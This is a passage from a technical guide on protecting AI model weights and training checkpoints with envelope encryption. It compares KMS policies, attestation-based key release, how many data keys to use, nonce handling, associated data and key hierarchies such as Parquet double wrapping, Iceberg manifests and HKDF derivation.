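This policy statement lets machines with the serving-host role unwrap data keys under this KEK. The asterisk is safe because, in a policy attached to a key, it means only that key. The training KEK has a similar statement that names the training role. The KMS rejects a serving host's request to unwrap a training checkpoint's key.

The same asterisk defeats this method if it appears in a role's permissions. AWS also lets administrators attach permissions to a role, and a key's default policy accepts them. If the serving role is allowed to decrypt with `"Resource": "*"`, the asterisk covers every key that accepts such permissions, and the classes are no longer separate. The separate KEKs still exist and the key policies still look correct, so a reviewer has to check each role's permissions as well as each key's policy.

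### One KEK with conditions on its context

A developer can also keep one KEK and attach a label to every data key. When the writing process asks AWS for a data key, it can supply name-and-value pairs such as `class=serving`, which AWS calls the encryption context. The KMS uses the pairs as associated data when it wraps the key. Anyone who wants the key unwrapped must supply exactly the same pairs, and a policy can specify which values each role may use:

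```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/serving-host"},
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {"kms:EncryptionContext:class": "serving"}
  }
}
```

The method needs both a policy check and an associated-data check to stop a serving host from unwrapping a key labelled `class=training`. If the host gives the true label, the policy denies the request. If it gives `class=serving` instead, the policy allows the request, but decryption fails because the associated data does not match.

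The easiest way to defeat this control is through permission to rewrap keys. AWS has an operation that unwraps a key and wraps it again inside the service, and the caller can change the context when using it. A maintenance job that may rewrap any key with any context can therefore relabel a training key as a serving key, which the serving host can then open under its existing policy. The developer should limit which labels such a job can read and write, or require it to keep the label the same.

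The labels also have to exist when the developer writes the rules. If the context records only a checkpoint ID, a policy can't check the class, and adding the class later means rewrapping every data key. Cloud storage that manages encryption itself may also choose the context. For example, Amazon's S3 Bucket Keys option replaces each object's name in the context with the bucket's name, so rules about single objects stop working.

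The label on a wrapped data key restricts readers only because the KMS, which they don't control, checks it before releasing the key. Associated data on the weights doesn't restrict a reader who already has the data key. Parquet, for example, can store the file's identity unencrypted in the file and include it in the associated data for every part. This lets an honest reader detect a swapped file, but anyone with the data key can copy the identity from the file and use it to decrypt.

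### A key broker that checks hardware evidence

The first two methods identify a reader by its account, so they offer little protection against a hosting partner, whose administrators can take over any account on their own machines. A key broker can instead require attestation, which is hardware-signed evidence of what software the machine is running. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine designed to keep its memory hidden even from the machine's owner. The evidence includes a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, which the broker compares with a list of approved fingerprints.

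A simplified rule in Rego might look like this:

```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.key == "serving-kek"
    input.node_measurement in data.approved_nodes
    input.workload_measurement in data.approved_serving_builds
}
```

The last line is easy to leave out. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes what happens without it. The company runs a version of Kubernetes, which manages groups of containers, called pods, across many machines. The hardware evidence covers what a machine loaded at launch, before anyone knew which pods would run there, so two pods with different software on the same machine present identical evidence. If the rule relied on that evidence alone, any pod could fetch a key meant for another.

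Confidential AI had to add an identity for each workload and tie it to the evidence. That identity could not come from the Kubernetes control plane, which assigns pods to machines, because the design assumes the control plane may be hostile and could give a pod a false identity. In the resulting system, a pod that runs a different program, or the right program with different arguments, can get the encrypted volume but not its key. Arguments matter because a legitimate program may have an option that writes out the weights.

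Attestation also cannot make the approved software safe. If the approved serving build can export weights, the broker will still release the key to a machine running it. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against vulnerable inference code, physical attacks or a compromised key-release administrator. The last of these is especially relevant to outside hosting, because a partner that runs both the servers and the broker can approve its own software, and the attestation evidence then no longer protects the developer from the partner.

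The methods also differ in how much work it takes to change a class. With separate KEKs or context labels, moving tensors to a new class means rewrapping their data keys, up to 70,000 of them for an export with a key per tensor. A broker that unwraps data keys itself and releases them one at a time needs only a new rule, which suits the researcher who wants different tensors each month. If a broker returns a KEK instead, that KEK must cover only one class, or the broker repeats the problem of the single master key. For the few stable classes in the example, separate KEKs seem the best default because a reviewer can list who may use each one. Context labels are a reasonable addition for finer details such as the training stage. A broker is worth the added complexity mainly where the developer does not control the hosts, and it can then be the only caller allowed to use that class's KEK.

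### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a proposed standard for the hosting partner's case. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes it as an open specification that has not reached version 1.0. The manifest identifies a particular set of weights and lists the serving software and hardware evidence that the parties accept. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it.

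A release proceeds as follows:

1. The serving software asks the broker for a challenge, a fresh value that works only once.
2. It creates a temporary key pair, and the hardware signs evidence that ties together the challenge, the software's measurement and the temporary public key. If the manifest requires it, the GPU supplies evidence too.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the measurement is on the manifest's list.
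4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key with the temporary public key, so only the software that supplied the evidence can read it.
5. The software has to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it fails to, it must stop serving and erase the key.

The temporary key stops an attacker from relaying someone else's valid evidence and collecting the model key. The broker also has to know in advance which manifest to trust. Otherwise an attacker could submit a manifest with permissive terms, validly signed with their own keys.

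Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in the Azure and Google clouds. The much simpler public demonstration runs the broker and the serving software in one ordinary Python process, with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one.

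The reference software passes all 91 cases in the public test suite, which cover manifest signatures, key release, continued custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. All the cases use synthetic certificates, and none checks the cryptographic evidence from a GPU, where the decrypted weights of a large model would mostly be. A pass therefore confirms the protocol's logic, but as Pogorelec points out, a builder has to test the hardware separately on the machines it plans to use. Even working hardware checks cannot distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a signing key that an attacker extracted from a chip.

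Erasing the key is also hard to verify. The Agentic AI Foundation article notes that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key is gone from memory. A developer who relies on expiry to end a partner's access would need to test that both the key and the decrypted weights have been erased.

Both published accounts describe releasing a single key for the model named in the manifest, and neither mentions keys for individual layers or tensors. On that description, each manifest defines one access class, however many data keys the builder uses underneath. A builder who wanted separate access to an adapter would presumably give it its own manifest. Key release for the whole model is enough for the hosting partner, because the serving software needs every tensor in the export.

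## Choosing what each data key covers

A developer with a few access classes still has to decide how many data keys to use within each one. The number affects how easily software can write and load a checkpoint, and how much the developer loses if a key leaks or a wrapped key is damaged.

Repairing damaged weight data is much the same under every option. If a disk error changes one 2 MiB segment, its tag no longer matches, and the reader can fetch an intact copy from another region. Replacing ciphertext with an identical copy requires no key. A damaged wrapped key is more serious, because all data encrypted with that key becomes unreadable unless the developer has a second copy of the wrapped key.

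### One key per shard

One key per shard is the easiest option for the processes that write the checkpoint. In PyTorch's library, each process saves only its own pieces of the tensors. It can get one data key, pack its pieces into about 3,260 segments of 2 MiB, and number them from zero. No other process encrypts with that key, so the processes don't have to coordinate nonces. If the job restarts in the same arrangement, each process again needs one key.

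Many checkpoints are loaded in a different sharding layout from the one in which they were saved. Over six months on ByteDance's platform, Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 cases of resharding when pre-training resumed (about 5% of the total), 13,080 when a model moved to another training stage, and 19,844 for evaluation. That is about 190 cases a day. The resumed pre-training jobs changed layout because, for example, engineers had removed faulty machines or lengthened the training sequences.

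ByteDance used to reshard offline, with a separate job that downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded a new copy. This took 31 minutes on average for a resuming training job and about 10 minutes for an evaluation. With encryption, the job would also have to decrypt the whole checkpoint and re-encrypt it under keys for the new layout. The newer approach, used in both PyTorch's library and ByteDance's, leaves the stored files unchanged, and each reader works out which byte ranges it needs. The old shard keys therefore stay in use, and the readers have to obtain them.

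Wan and colleagues illustrate resharding with six processes that load eight saved files. If the data were one long row cut into equal parts, each process would need one and a third files' worth of data. With one key per file, every process would fetch two keys, and four of the eight keys would go to two processes each.

The example model shows what happens at scale. Suppose 2,048 training processes each held an equal slice of every large matrix when they saved the checkpoint. An expert matrix has 14.7 million numbers, so each slice has 7,168 of them, or 14 KB in 16-bit form. An evaluation job with 64 processes now loads the 2 TB of 16-bit weights. How many keys it needs depends on how it divides the model:

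- It may also cut every matrix into equal slices, one per process. The first reader then needs the slices from writers 1 to 32, the second those from writers 33 to 64, and so on. Each reader fetches 32 shard keys.
- It may use expert parallelism, with six whole experts from every layer on each process. Every one of those matrices has a slice in all 2,048 shards, so each reader fetches all 2,048 keys, and the job as a whole makes 131,072 fetches.

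The second arrangement is natural for a mixture-of-experts model. The table gives the number of keys per reader for all four arrangements, ignoring small tensors that the training job did not shard.

| One data key per | Reader with a slice of every matrix | Reader with six whole experts per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 70,000 | About 2,000 |
| Shard | 32 | 2,048 |
| File | 4 | 256 |
| Checkpoint | 1 | 1 |

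The 2,000 in the first row is 1,080 expert matrices plus roughly 900 shared tensors. This is close to a worst case for shard keys. A training job that itself used expert parallelism would spread each expert over fewer processes, so its readers would need fewer keys.

An attacker who takes over a reader that has all 2,048 shard keys can decrypt the entire checkpoint, just as they could with a single checkpoint key. Shard keys therefore limit what an attacker gets from a training server, but may not limit what the same attacker gets from an evaluation server a few hours later.

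Partial loading is worse still, because a researcher who wants one 29 MB expert matrix from this checkpoint needs all 2,048 shard keys. Segments must also be decrypted whole, so if each writer packed its slices into 2 MiB segments, the researcher has to read at least 2,048 segments, or 4.3 GB. Using fewer keys would not reduce that amount, which depends on the segment size and the training layout. Using 64 KiB segments would reduce it to about 134 MB.

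If a shard's wrapped key is lost, that shard's 6.8 GB becomes unreadable. The shard holds a slice of every large matrix, so none of them is complete without it. A developer who notices at once may be able to save the shard again from the copy in CPU memory. Otherwise the job has to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

### One key per file

In the example, one of the eight processes on each server can encrypt the merged file and number its 26,000 segments, again without coordinating with other servers. After resharding, a file key behaves like a shard key that covers eight times as much data, as the table shows.

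File keys work well with ordinary storage tools, which copy, check and restore whole files. If a file's header contains its wrapped key, restoring the file also restores the key, and the reader needs only permission to unwrap that key.

The drawback of using one key per file is that the number of files is often a performance setting. NVIDIA's NeMo creates two files per process by default, and its documentation suggests raising that number to use more write bandwidth. Without merging, the example would have 4,096 files, so each file key would cover less data than a shard key. An engineer who tunes the write speed would also change the number of keys, perhaps without knowing it. A developer who chooses file keys should therefore also fix a target file size.

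File keys work better for the serving export, where each matrix is in one piece. Each of the 200 files holds about 350 tensors and 10 GB. If the export job writes the layers in order, a host that runs 15 of the 60 layers needs about 50 file keys. Someone who wants one expert matrix needs one key and 14 or 15 segments.

### One key per tensor

A tensor keeps its name however the software divides it, so a key assigned to one tensor still covers it after resharding. A reader that needs one tensor needs only one key under any layout. If a wrapped key is lost, the developer loses one tensor from one step's checkpoint. The developer might substitute the same tensor from a neighbouring checkpoint, though the result would no longer be an exact copy.

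Writing is much harder. In the layout above, each of the 2,048 processes has a slice of nearly all 280,000 arrays, so it needs nearly 280,000 keys to save 6.8 GB. It also can't pack slices of different tensors into one segment, because each segment is encrypted under a single key. The slices average 24 KB, so the checkpoint has about 573 million segments instead of 6.7 million. Each segment needs a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag, which together add 16 GB across the checkpoint. That is only about 0.1% of its size, but the software has to keep track of every segment.

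There is also a security problem, because 2,048 processes now encrypt under the same key. AES-GCM uses the key and nonce to generate a stream of random-looking bits, and combines that stream with the data by exclusive-or (XOR). If two processes use the same nonce for different data $P_1$ and $P_2$, the streams are identical and cancel out:

$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = P_1 \oplus P_2$$

If two slices are encrypted with the same key and nonce, an attacker who has both ciphertexts and knows one slice can calculate the other. Early in training, some slices of the optimiser state may be all zeros, which makes them easy to guess. A repeated nonce can also let an attacker work out the value that protects the tags, and then forge data that passes the check. A programmer could easily cause this by accident by starting each process's counter at zero, which is safe with shard keys but would give 2,048 slices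 the same nonce under a shared key.

One fix is to give each writer a subkey. The writer calculates it from the tensor key with a key derivation function, a one-way function that turns one key into many:

$$K_{t,w} = \mathrm{KDF}(K_t,\; a \,\|\, w)$$

Here $K_t$ is the tensor key, $w$ is the writer's number, $a$ is the number of the save attempt, and the bars mean that $a$ and $w$ are joined. Every writer can count its nonces from zero because no two writers have the same subkey. A reader recalculates the subkey from the tensor key, so the manifest has to record only $a$ and $w$. Google's German guide to encrypting large files, *Ich möchte große Dateien oder Datenstreams verschlüsseln*, recommends the key type AES128_GCM_HKDF_1MB for most file encryption. This key type also derives a fresh key for each file or stream from one long-term key.

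The other fix is to keep a single key and assign each writer its own range of nonces. An AES-GCM nonce is usually 12 bytes long, so the first four can hold the writer's number and the last eight a counter. Writer 5 then uses (5, 0), (5, 1), (5, 2) and so on, which never overlap with writer 6's nonces.

Random nonces would also work, because 12 random bytes almost never repeat within one tensor, but they have to come from the operating system's secure generator. Nonces from the training software's own generator could repeat across processes, because the software often gives every process the same random seed to make results repeatable. They could also repeat after a restart, because Wan and colleagues list the generator's state among the things a checkpoint saves and restores.

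Either fix also has to handle retries. If a save fails halfway, the job may go back to an earlier checkpoint and reach the same step again. The weights may differ slightly the second time, because GPU arithmetic is not always exactly repeatable. If the writers reuse the old key and counters, they encrypt different data with the same nonces. Using a new data key for each attempt avoids this, as does including the attempt number when deriving the subkey.

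### One key per checkpoint

If one data key covers the whole checkpoint, a single process requests it from the KMS and sends it to the other 2,047. All 2,048 processes encrypt under that key, so they need subkeys or assigned nonce ranges for the whole checkpoint, as they would for a shared tensor. They can pack slices of many tensors into full-sized segments. A reader needs only one key to load any part of the checkpoint in any arrangement.

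Losing the wrapped key now makes all 14 TB unreadable. But a wrapped key takes up roughly a hundred bytes at most, so the developer can keep many copies of it.

The main disadvantage of a single checkpoint key is that every training server can decrypt the whole checkpoint, whereas a file key would limit each server to the 55 GB it wrote. That limit holds only if the developer's permissions enforce it. If all 256 servers share one account that may unwrap every file key, an attacker on one server can use that account to unwrap the other 255. For training checkpoints, file keys therefore seem sensible if the launcher gives each server its own permissions, and a single checkpoint key seems sensible if it doesn't. Shard and tensor keys add many more keys but little protection beyond what file keys provide.

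### Tensorizer and CryptoTensors

Two published formats for exported weights use opposite approaches to key coverage. Tensorizer, from the cloud company CoreWeave, encrypts all the weights in a serialised file under one 256-bit key. According to its *Tensor Encryption* documentation, the software splits the weights into segments of up to 2 MiB and encrypts each one separately with the cipher XSalsa20-Poly1305. It stores the authentication tags elsewhere in the file, so the encrypted weights are the same length as the originals and can be decrypted in place. Throughput reaches 31 GiB per second on about 26 processor cores, so decrypting the 2 TB export would take about a minute. The serving engine vLLM can already load Tensorizer files, including encrypted ones, as described in its guide *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer*.

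CryptoTensors, the format from Zhu and colleagues, gives each tensor its own key. They tested it on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using one server with an ordinary hard disk and repeating each measurement 20 times. The format added about 0.25 KB of header data per tensor, which came to only 178 KB for the largest model. Saving took about 62% longer on average and 96% longer in the worst case, the 32-billion-parameter model, whose save time rose from 77 to 150 seconds.

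Most of that delay comes from copying memory and has little to do with the number of keys. The two smallest models both have 311 tensors and therefore 311 keys, but encryption added 1.3 seconds when saving the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 3.6 seconds when saving the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The added time grew almost in proportion to model size. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a version with one key per file, which would have directly measured the time the extra keys add, but these figures suggest that it is small.

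Loading slowed down more. The largest model took 108 seconds to load in Hugging Face's Transformers library, up from 21, and 112 seconds in vLLM, up from 8. In a profile of one large tensor loading, decryption took 14% of the time, and copying the data and converting it into a Python object took most of the rest. Once loaded, models ran at about their normal speed.

Those results are for version 1 of the format, which encrypts each tensor as a single block. According to its source code, CryptoTensors 0.2.3 writes version 2 by default. Version 2 still gives each tensor a random key under one master key, but encrypts the tensor in 2 MiB segments, several at a time. On Unix systems, the loader reads each segment directly into its final place in memory and decrypts it there, which removes one of the slow copies. In recent Python versions, frameworks can also use the decrypted data without copying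 it again. The loading times above are therefore probably out of date, but saving still begins by copying the whole tensor.

| | Tensorizer | CryptoTensors version 1 | CryptoTensors version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data key covers | A serialised file | A tensor | A tensor |
| Segment size | Up to 2 MiB | The whole tensor | 2 MiB by default |
| Tensor names and shapes | Readable, not authenticated | Readable, signed | Readable, signed |
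| Detects reordered segments | No | Not applicable | Yes |

Version 2 uses a form of assigned nonces. In its CryptoTensors encryption code, each tensor gets 12 random bytes as a starting nonce, and the software adds the segment's number to the last four. If the addition would overflow, the software stops with an error, which is much better than repeating a nonce. Because the starting value is random, overflow will occasionally happen. In the example's export, with 14 segments in each expert matrix, about one save in 5,000 would fail and need a retry. Setting the last four bytes to zero at the start would avoid the problem.

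The header now grows with the size of the tensors as well as their number, because it stores a tag for every segment. An expert matrix with 14 segments needs about 0.5 KB of header space instead of 0.25 KB. That is still trivial when the checkpoint is split across 200 files. If an entire training checkpoint were stored in a single file, its 6.7 million tags would take up more than 140 MB as text, exceeding the 100 MB header limit in Hugging Face's safetensors format.

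Opening a version 2 file unwraps every tensor key in it, even if the program needs only one tensor, so a compromised reader still exposes the whole file.

A reviewer should also check the code instead of relying on the summary. The CryptoTensors documentation states in one place that the master key encrypts the entire header, but in the code the master key encrypts only the tensor keys.

### Swapped, missing and outdated parts

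An attacker who can write to storage but has no keys can still move encrypted data around. Tensorizer's documentation says that its encryption doesn't protect against reordered or missing segments. All the segments in a file share a key, so if the attacker swaps two segments along with their tags, both still decrypt correctly, but in the wrong places. The experts in a layer have matrices of the same shape, so an attacker could overwrite one expert with another.

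Associated data prevents this by tying each segment to its place. Apache Parquet's specification builds the associated data for each encrypted part of a file from two components. The first is an optional prefix that identifies the file, such as `employees_23May2018.part0`. The second is a suffix that the software always adds. For a page of column values, it contains:

- a random identifier for the file
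- one byte for the type of part, such as a data page or an index
- two bytes each for the row group (a block of rows), the column and the page.

If an attacker swaps pages 3 and 7 of a column, the reader tries to decrypt the data from page 7 with associated data that specifies page 3, and the tag doesn't match. The random identifier stops the attacker from moving a page between two files under the same key. The attacker could still replace the entire file with an older one, since the old file is consistent with its own identifier. To detect that, the reader needs to check the prefix against an expected value. It also needs the expected number of files to detect a missing one. Parquet leaves the prefix off by default because the writer has to supply it, so a checkpoint designer who copies the scheme should make it compulsory.

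Position numbers do not reveal that the end of a file is missing, because the remaining segments are all in the right places. The file encryption tool age solves this with its nonce, which is an 11-byte counter followed by a byte that marks the last segment. If someone cuts the file short, the new last segment lacks the mark and decryption fails. A writer that knows the number of segments in advance can put it in the associated data instead.

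Separate keys prevent some swaps even without associated data, because a segment from one tensor does not decrypt under another tensor's key. But the wrapped keys are also in storage, so an attacker can swap two tensors along with their wrapped keys unless a signature covers the record of which key belongs to which tensor, or the wrapping includes the tensor's name as associated data. CryptoTensors leaves the associated data empty and relies on the signed header. This design detects swapped tensors, and it detects reordered segments because each segment's position determines its nonce. An old file with a valid signature still passes, so the reader has to check the version separately.

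For a sharded checkpoint, the designer also has to decide what "position" means. With a tensor key, a segment contains data from one tensor, and its associated data can consist of:

- the checkpoint ID
- the tensor's name, and whether the data is weights, the 32-bit copy, momentum or variance
- where the slice begins in the full tensor
- the segment's number within the slice and the total number of segments.

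This description stays correct even if someone later merges the shards into different files. It also makes the checkpoint's metadata less critical, because decryption fails if an attacker edits the metadata so that one expert's name points to another expert's bytes.

With a shard, file or checkpoint key, a packed segment can contain slices of more than a hundred tensors. Its associated data can then identify only the shard and segment number, and the metadata alone determines which bytes belong to which tensor. An attacker who can edit that metadata can swap experts without changing the ciphertext, so the design has to sign the metadata file or put it in the authenticated key manifest. The associated data should also use a permanent shard number, because a file name would stop matching after a merge or a move.

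Cryptomator's *Vault Cryptography* describes the simplest case, in which each file gets one random key. The program, which encrypts files before they go to cloud storage, splits each file into 32 KiB segments and uses the segment number and a random value from the file's header as associated data when encrypting each segment.

### Whether the cipher limits the choice

AES-GCM limits how much one key should cover. According to Parquet's specification, the US standards institute NIST allows at most $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) encryptions under one key when the nonces are random. Each segment counts as one encryption. Beyond that limit, the chance of a repeated nonce exceeds what NIST accepts.

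| Data under one key | Segments of 2 MiB | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One 50 MB tensor | 24 | Almost none |
| One 55 GB file | 26,000 | 0.0006% |
| One 14 TB checkpoint | 6.7 million | 0.16% |
| 2,000 checkpoints | 13.4 billion | 311% |

A single key can therefore cover any one checkpoint while staying well below the limit, but not all the checkpoints in a region. Smaller segments use up the limit faster. With Cryptomator's 32 KiB segments, one checkpoint would use about 10% of the limit, so the developer would have to change keys after at most ten checkpoints.

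Parquet's specification also warns that each distributed writer can count its own encryptions but not those the others make under the same key, so the larger system has to account for the total when it assigns keys. In the example, the developer could allow each of the 2,048 processes $2^{21}$ encryptions (about 2.1 million), for a total of exactly $2^{32}$. With packed segments, each process needs only about 3,260.

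AES-GCM also limits a single encryption to about 69 GB. A 55 GB file would fit in one call, but a 14 TB checkpoint would have to be split. A designer would want to split the 55 GB file into smaller segments too, because a reader would otherwise have to process the whole file before it could verify any of it.

Using too many keys could in theory also be a weakness. With one key per tensor, the 2,000 checkpoints in a region have 280,000 × 2,000 = 560 million data keys. An attacker who would accept any of these keys can compare each guess with all of them at once. This makes a successful guess up to 560 million times more likely, which reduces the effective key length by at most about $\log_2(560{,}000{,}000) \approx 29$ bits.

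Attacking about 2^29 keys at once would reduce the strength of a 256-bit key to 227 bits, still far beyond any conceivable search. A 128-bit key would keep 99 bits. At a billion billion guesses per second, searching that many possibilities would take about 20,000 years and yield the key to one tensor at one training step. The attack also requires that each guess can be checked against all the keys at once, for example because each key encrypted the same known data with the same nonce. If every key starts from a random nonce, the attacker has to test each guess against each key separately and loses most of the advantage. A designer can therefore use any number of data keys, from one per tensor to one per checkpoint, without weakening the encryption in practice, so long as no nonce repeats under the same key.

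## Arranging the keys that encrypt other keys

Every data key must be encrypted with another key, and these upper keys can be arranged in several ways. The examples below follow one reader as it loads a single expert matrix from layer 12 of the serving export. They mostly assume one data key per tensor, because the arrangements differ most when there are many data keys. The export then has 70,000 data keys under the serving access class's KEK, which never leaves the KMS.

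### Wrapping every data key directly

The simplest arrangement has no keys in between:

```
class KEK (stays in the KMS)
├── data key for tensor 1
├── data key for tensor 2
│   ...
└── data key for tensor 70,000
```

1. The reader finds the matrix's entry in the file header and copies out the wrapped data key.
2. It sends the wrapped key to the KMS.
3. The KMS checks the reader's permission, unwraps the key under the class KEK and returns it.
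4. The reader decrypts the matrix's 14 or 15 segments.

In this arrangement, each key that leaves the KMS opens only one tensor, so the KMS log lists exactly which tensors someone opened with a stolen account. The developer can also make one tensor permanently unreadable by erasing every copy of its wrapped key.

The drawback is that a server must make 70,000 KMS requests, one per tensor, whenever it loads the export. If the developer replaces the KEK, rewrapping all the tensor keys takes another 70,000. With 200 file keys instead, both numbers would be small enough to ignore.

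### Double wrapping in Parquet

Software for the Parquet table format can put a local KEK between the KMS and the data keys. Apache Arrow's *Parquet Modular Encryption (Columnar Encryption)* calls this double wrapping and describes it as a way to minimise contact with the KMS.

```
class KEK (stays in the KMS)
└── local KEK (in the memory of writers and readers)
    ├── data key for tensor 1
    │   ...
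    └── data key for tensor 70,000
```

The job that writes the export generates the local KEK at random, has the KMS wrap it once, and then wraps all 70,000 data keys itself. A reader does the following:

1. It reads the matrix's wrapped data key and the wrapped local KEK. Parquet keeps these in the file's footer or in a separate file beside it.
2. It sends the wrapped local KEK to the KMS, which unwraps it and returns it.
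3. It unwraps the data key on its own machine and decrypts the matrix.
4. It keeps the local KEK in memory for the next tensor.

The other 69,999 tensors need no further KMS requests. But the reader's memory now holds a key to the whole export, the same exposure that the master key creates in CryptoTensors. The KMS log records that someone fetched the local KEK, but not which tensors they opened.

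According to a comment in the Apache Arrow source code, each writer process creates one local KEK for each master key it uses, so two access classes with different master keys in the KMS stay separate. If a training process keeps the same local KEK for a week, someone who copies it on Monday can unwrap the data keys that the process wraps on Friday. They need access to the stored files but no further access to the KMS, so revoking their KMS permissions doesn't stop them. Creating a new local KEK for every checkpoint prevents this.

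One KEK per process also works poorly for a sharded checkpoint. In the example, one process on each of 256 servers encrypts a file under a single data key. If each process made its own local KEK for every checkpoint, 256 KEKs would each protect one data key, and the KMS would receive as many requests as before. With shard keys, there would be 2,048 KEKs and 2,048 data keys. Double wrapping saves requests only when one local KEK protects many data keys, so a training job would have to create one KEK per checkpoint and share it among the processes, which gives every server a key to the whole checkpoint.

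### Iceberg's chain of encrypted manifests

Apache Iceberg manages large tables that consist of many files. Each saved version of a table, called a snapshot, has a manifest list. The list names a set of manifests, and each manifest names some of the data files. Version 1.11, released in May 2026, added built-in encryption, and it uses these lists to carry the keys:

```
master key (stays in the KMS)
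└── KEK (wrapped, in the table metadata)
    └── key to the manifest list (encrypted, in the table metadata)
        └── manifest list: contains the keys to the manifests
            └── manifest: contains the keys to the data files
                └── data file
```

Nothing wraps the lower keys one by one. As Apache Iceberg's *Encryption* page explains, each data file's key is stored in its parent manifest, and Iceberg encrypts the whole manifest. A design document for Iceberg's Rust library, quoted in a code-review comment by xanderbailey, sets out how a reader works down the chain. For a file that contained the expert matrix, the steps would be:

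1. The reader looks up the snapshot in the table metadata and finds the encrypted key to its manifest list, along with the wrapped KEK.
2. The KMS unwraps the KEK. This is the only KMS request.
3. The reader uses the KEK to decrypt the manifest list's key, then decrypts the manifest list.
4. It takes the key to the right manifest from the list and decrypts that manifest.
5. It takes the data file's key from the manifest and decrypts the segments it needs.

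Google's *Announcing Apache Iceberg 1.11.0* (2026) describes this as three tiers in which each KEK wraps the key of every file. In Iceberg's own documentation, the KEK encrypts only the key to the manifest list. Replacing a KEK would require rewrapping a key for every file in Google's version, but only re-encrypting one small record per snapshot in the documented one.

A checkpoint could use the same pattern as Iceberg, although Iceberg doesn't store tensors. If each entry in the key manifest takes 100 bytes, a training checkpoint with a key per tensor would need 28 MB of entries, which is a lot to download to read one matrix. If the developer split the entries into 256 manifests, the reader would fetch about 110 KB plus a short list of the manifests. The export's 200 file keys would fit in a single 20 KB manifest, so it wouldn't need a list.

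The chain also makes tampering harder. If an attacker substitutes an old manifest, the key in the current manifest list won't decrypt it, and old data files are blocked in the same way. Only the table metadata at the top, which Iceberg leaves unencrypted, needs outside protection. If someone replaces that file with last month's copy, readers see a consistent but outdated table. Iceberg therefore requires the table's catalog, the service that directs readers to the current metadata, to keep the metadata in trusted or tamper-proof storage or check it against a separately stored checksum. The catalog must also prevent anyone from changing or removing the master key's ID.

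Losing a manifest is much more serious when it holds the wrapped keys than when each file carries its own, because everything those keys encrypt is lost too.

A designer should also change Iceberg's default KEK lifetime. In the Rust design, the software replaces a KEK after 730 days unless someone sets a shorter period, and readers keep the KEK cached in memory. If the example's whole training run were stored as one table, someone who copied a single KEK from a reader's memory could decrypt all 2,000 checkpoints. Using a new KEK for each major stage of training would limit the exposure to the checkpoints from one stage.

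### Calculating data keys from a parent

A developer can also avoid storing data keys altogether. The software calculates each one from a parent key and the tensor's name:

```
class KEK (stays in the KMS)
└── parent key (in the memory of writers and readers)
    ├── parent key + name of tensor 1       → data key 1
    ├── parent key + name of tensor 2       → data key 2
    │   ...
    └── parent key + name of tensor 70,000  → data key 70,000
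```

1. The reader sends the wrapped parent key to the KMS, which unwraps it and returns it.
2. It takes the matrix's name from the file header.
3. It calculates the matrix's data key from the parent key and the name.
4. It decrypts the matrix.

The usual tool is HKDF, which Krawczyk and Eronen (2010) specify in *HMAC-based Extract-and-Expand Key Derivation Function (HKDF)*. It has two steps. "Extract" turns uneven secret material, such as the result of a key exchange, into a uniformly random-looking key. A parent key that came from a secure random generator is already uniform, so the software can skip that step. "Expand" produces the new keys. For a 32-byte data key and the hash function SHA-256, it reduces to one calculation:

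$$K_t = \mathrm{HMAC}(K_p,\ \mathit{info} \,\|\, \mathtt{0x01})$$

Here $K_p$ is the parent key, and HMAC is a standard way to hash a message together with a secret key. The *info* input identifies what the new key is for. In a checkpoint, it would contain the checkpoint ID, the tensor's name and the save attempt number. These parts need fixed lengths or clear separators. Otherwise, tensor "23" of checkpoint 1 and tensor "3" of checkpoint 12 would produce the same *info* and share a key.

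A leaked data key doesn't help an attacker find any of its siblings. Cryptographers assume that someone without $K_p$ can't distinguish HMAC's outputs from a table of independent random values. In such a table, the entry for tensor 1 contains no information about the entry for tensor 2. A method for calculating $K_2$ from $K_1$ would therefore work on HMAC but fail on the random table, so it would distinguish the two, contrary to the assumption. The same reasoning rules out working back to $K_p$, and it still holds if the attacker has 69,999 of the 70,000 data keys. *Safecloud* (Magarshak, 2026), a design for encrypted storage on untrusted machines, gives a proof along these lines for a hierarchy built entirely from HKDF.

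A leaked parent exposes everything, because the tensor names aren't secret. The attacker puts each name into the formula and gets its data key.

If a parent key has its own data to encrypt, such as a key manifest, the software should not use the same 32 bytes for both jobs. *Cryptographic Enforcement of Information Flow Policies without Public Information* (2014) gives each node $y$ below a parent $x$ two values:

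$$s(y) = F(s(x), y) \qquad \kappa(y) = F(s(y), y)$$

$F$ is a function such as HMAC. The secret $s(y)$ is used only to calculate values further down, while $\kappa(y)$ encrypts data. A program that needs to read a checkpoint's manifest can be given $\kappa$ for that checkpoint without being able to calculate any tensor's key.

Deriving keys also makes it much easier to write a checkpoint with one key per tensor. Each training process obtains one parent key and calculates the rest in roughly a second, instead of obtaining nearly 280,000 random keys.

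Magarshak's design derives both the key and the nonce from the parent, so that identical content produces identical ciphertext and the storage network keeps only one copy. A checkpoint must not adopt this feature, because a tensor keeps its name while training changes its values. If two versions had the same parent and the same *info*, they would share both a key and a nonce, and AES-GCM is not secure when that pair is reused. Including the checkpoint ID and attempt number in *info* prevents this reuse.

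### Replacing or withdrawing one derived key

If the data key for one tensor leaks and that key was random, the developer generates another, re-encrypts the tensor and replaces the old wrapped key with the new one. A derived key has no stored copy to replace, and deriving it again from the same parent key and *info* always produces the leaked key.

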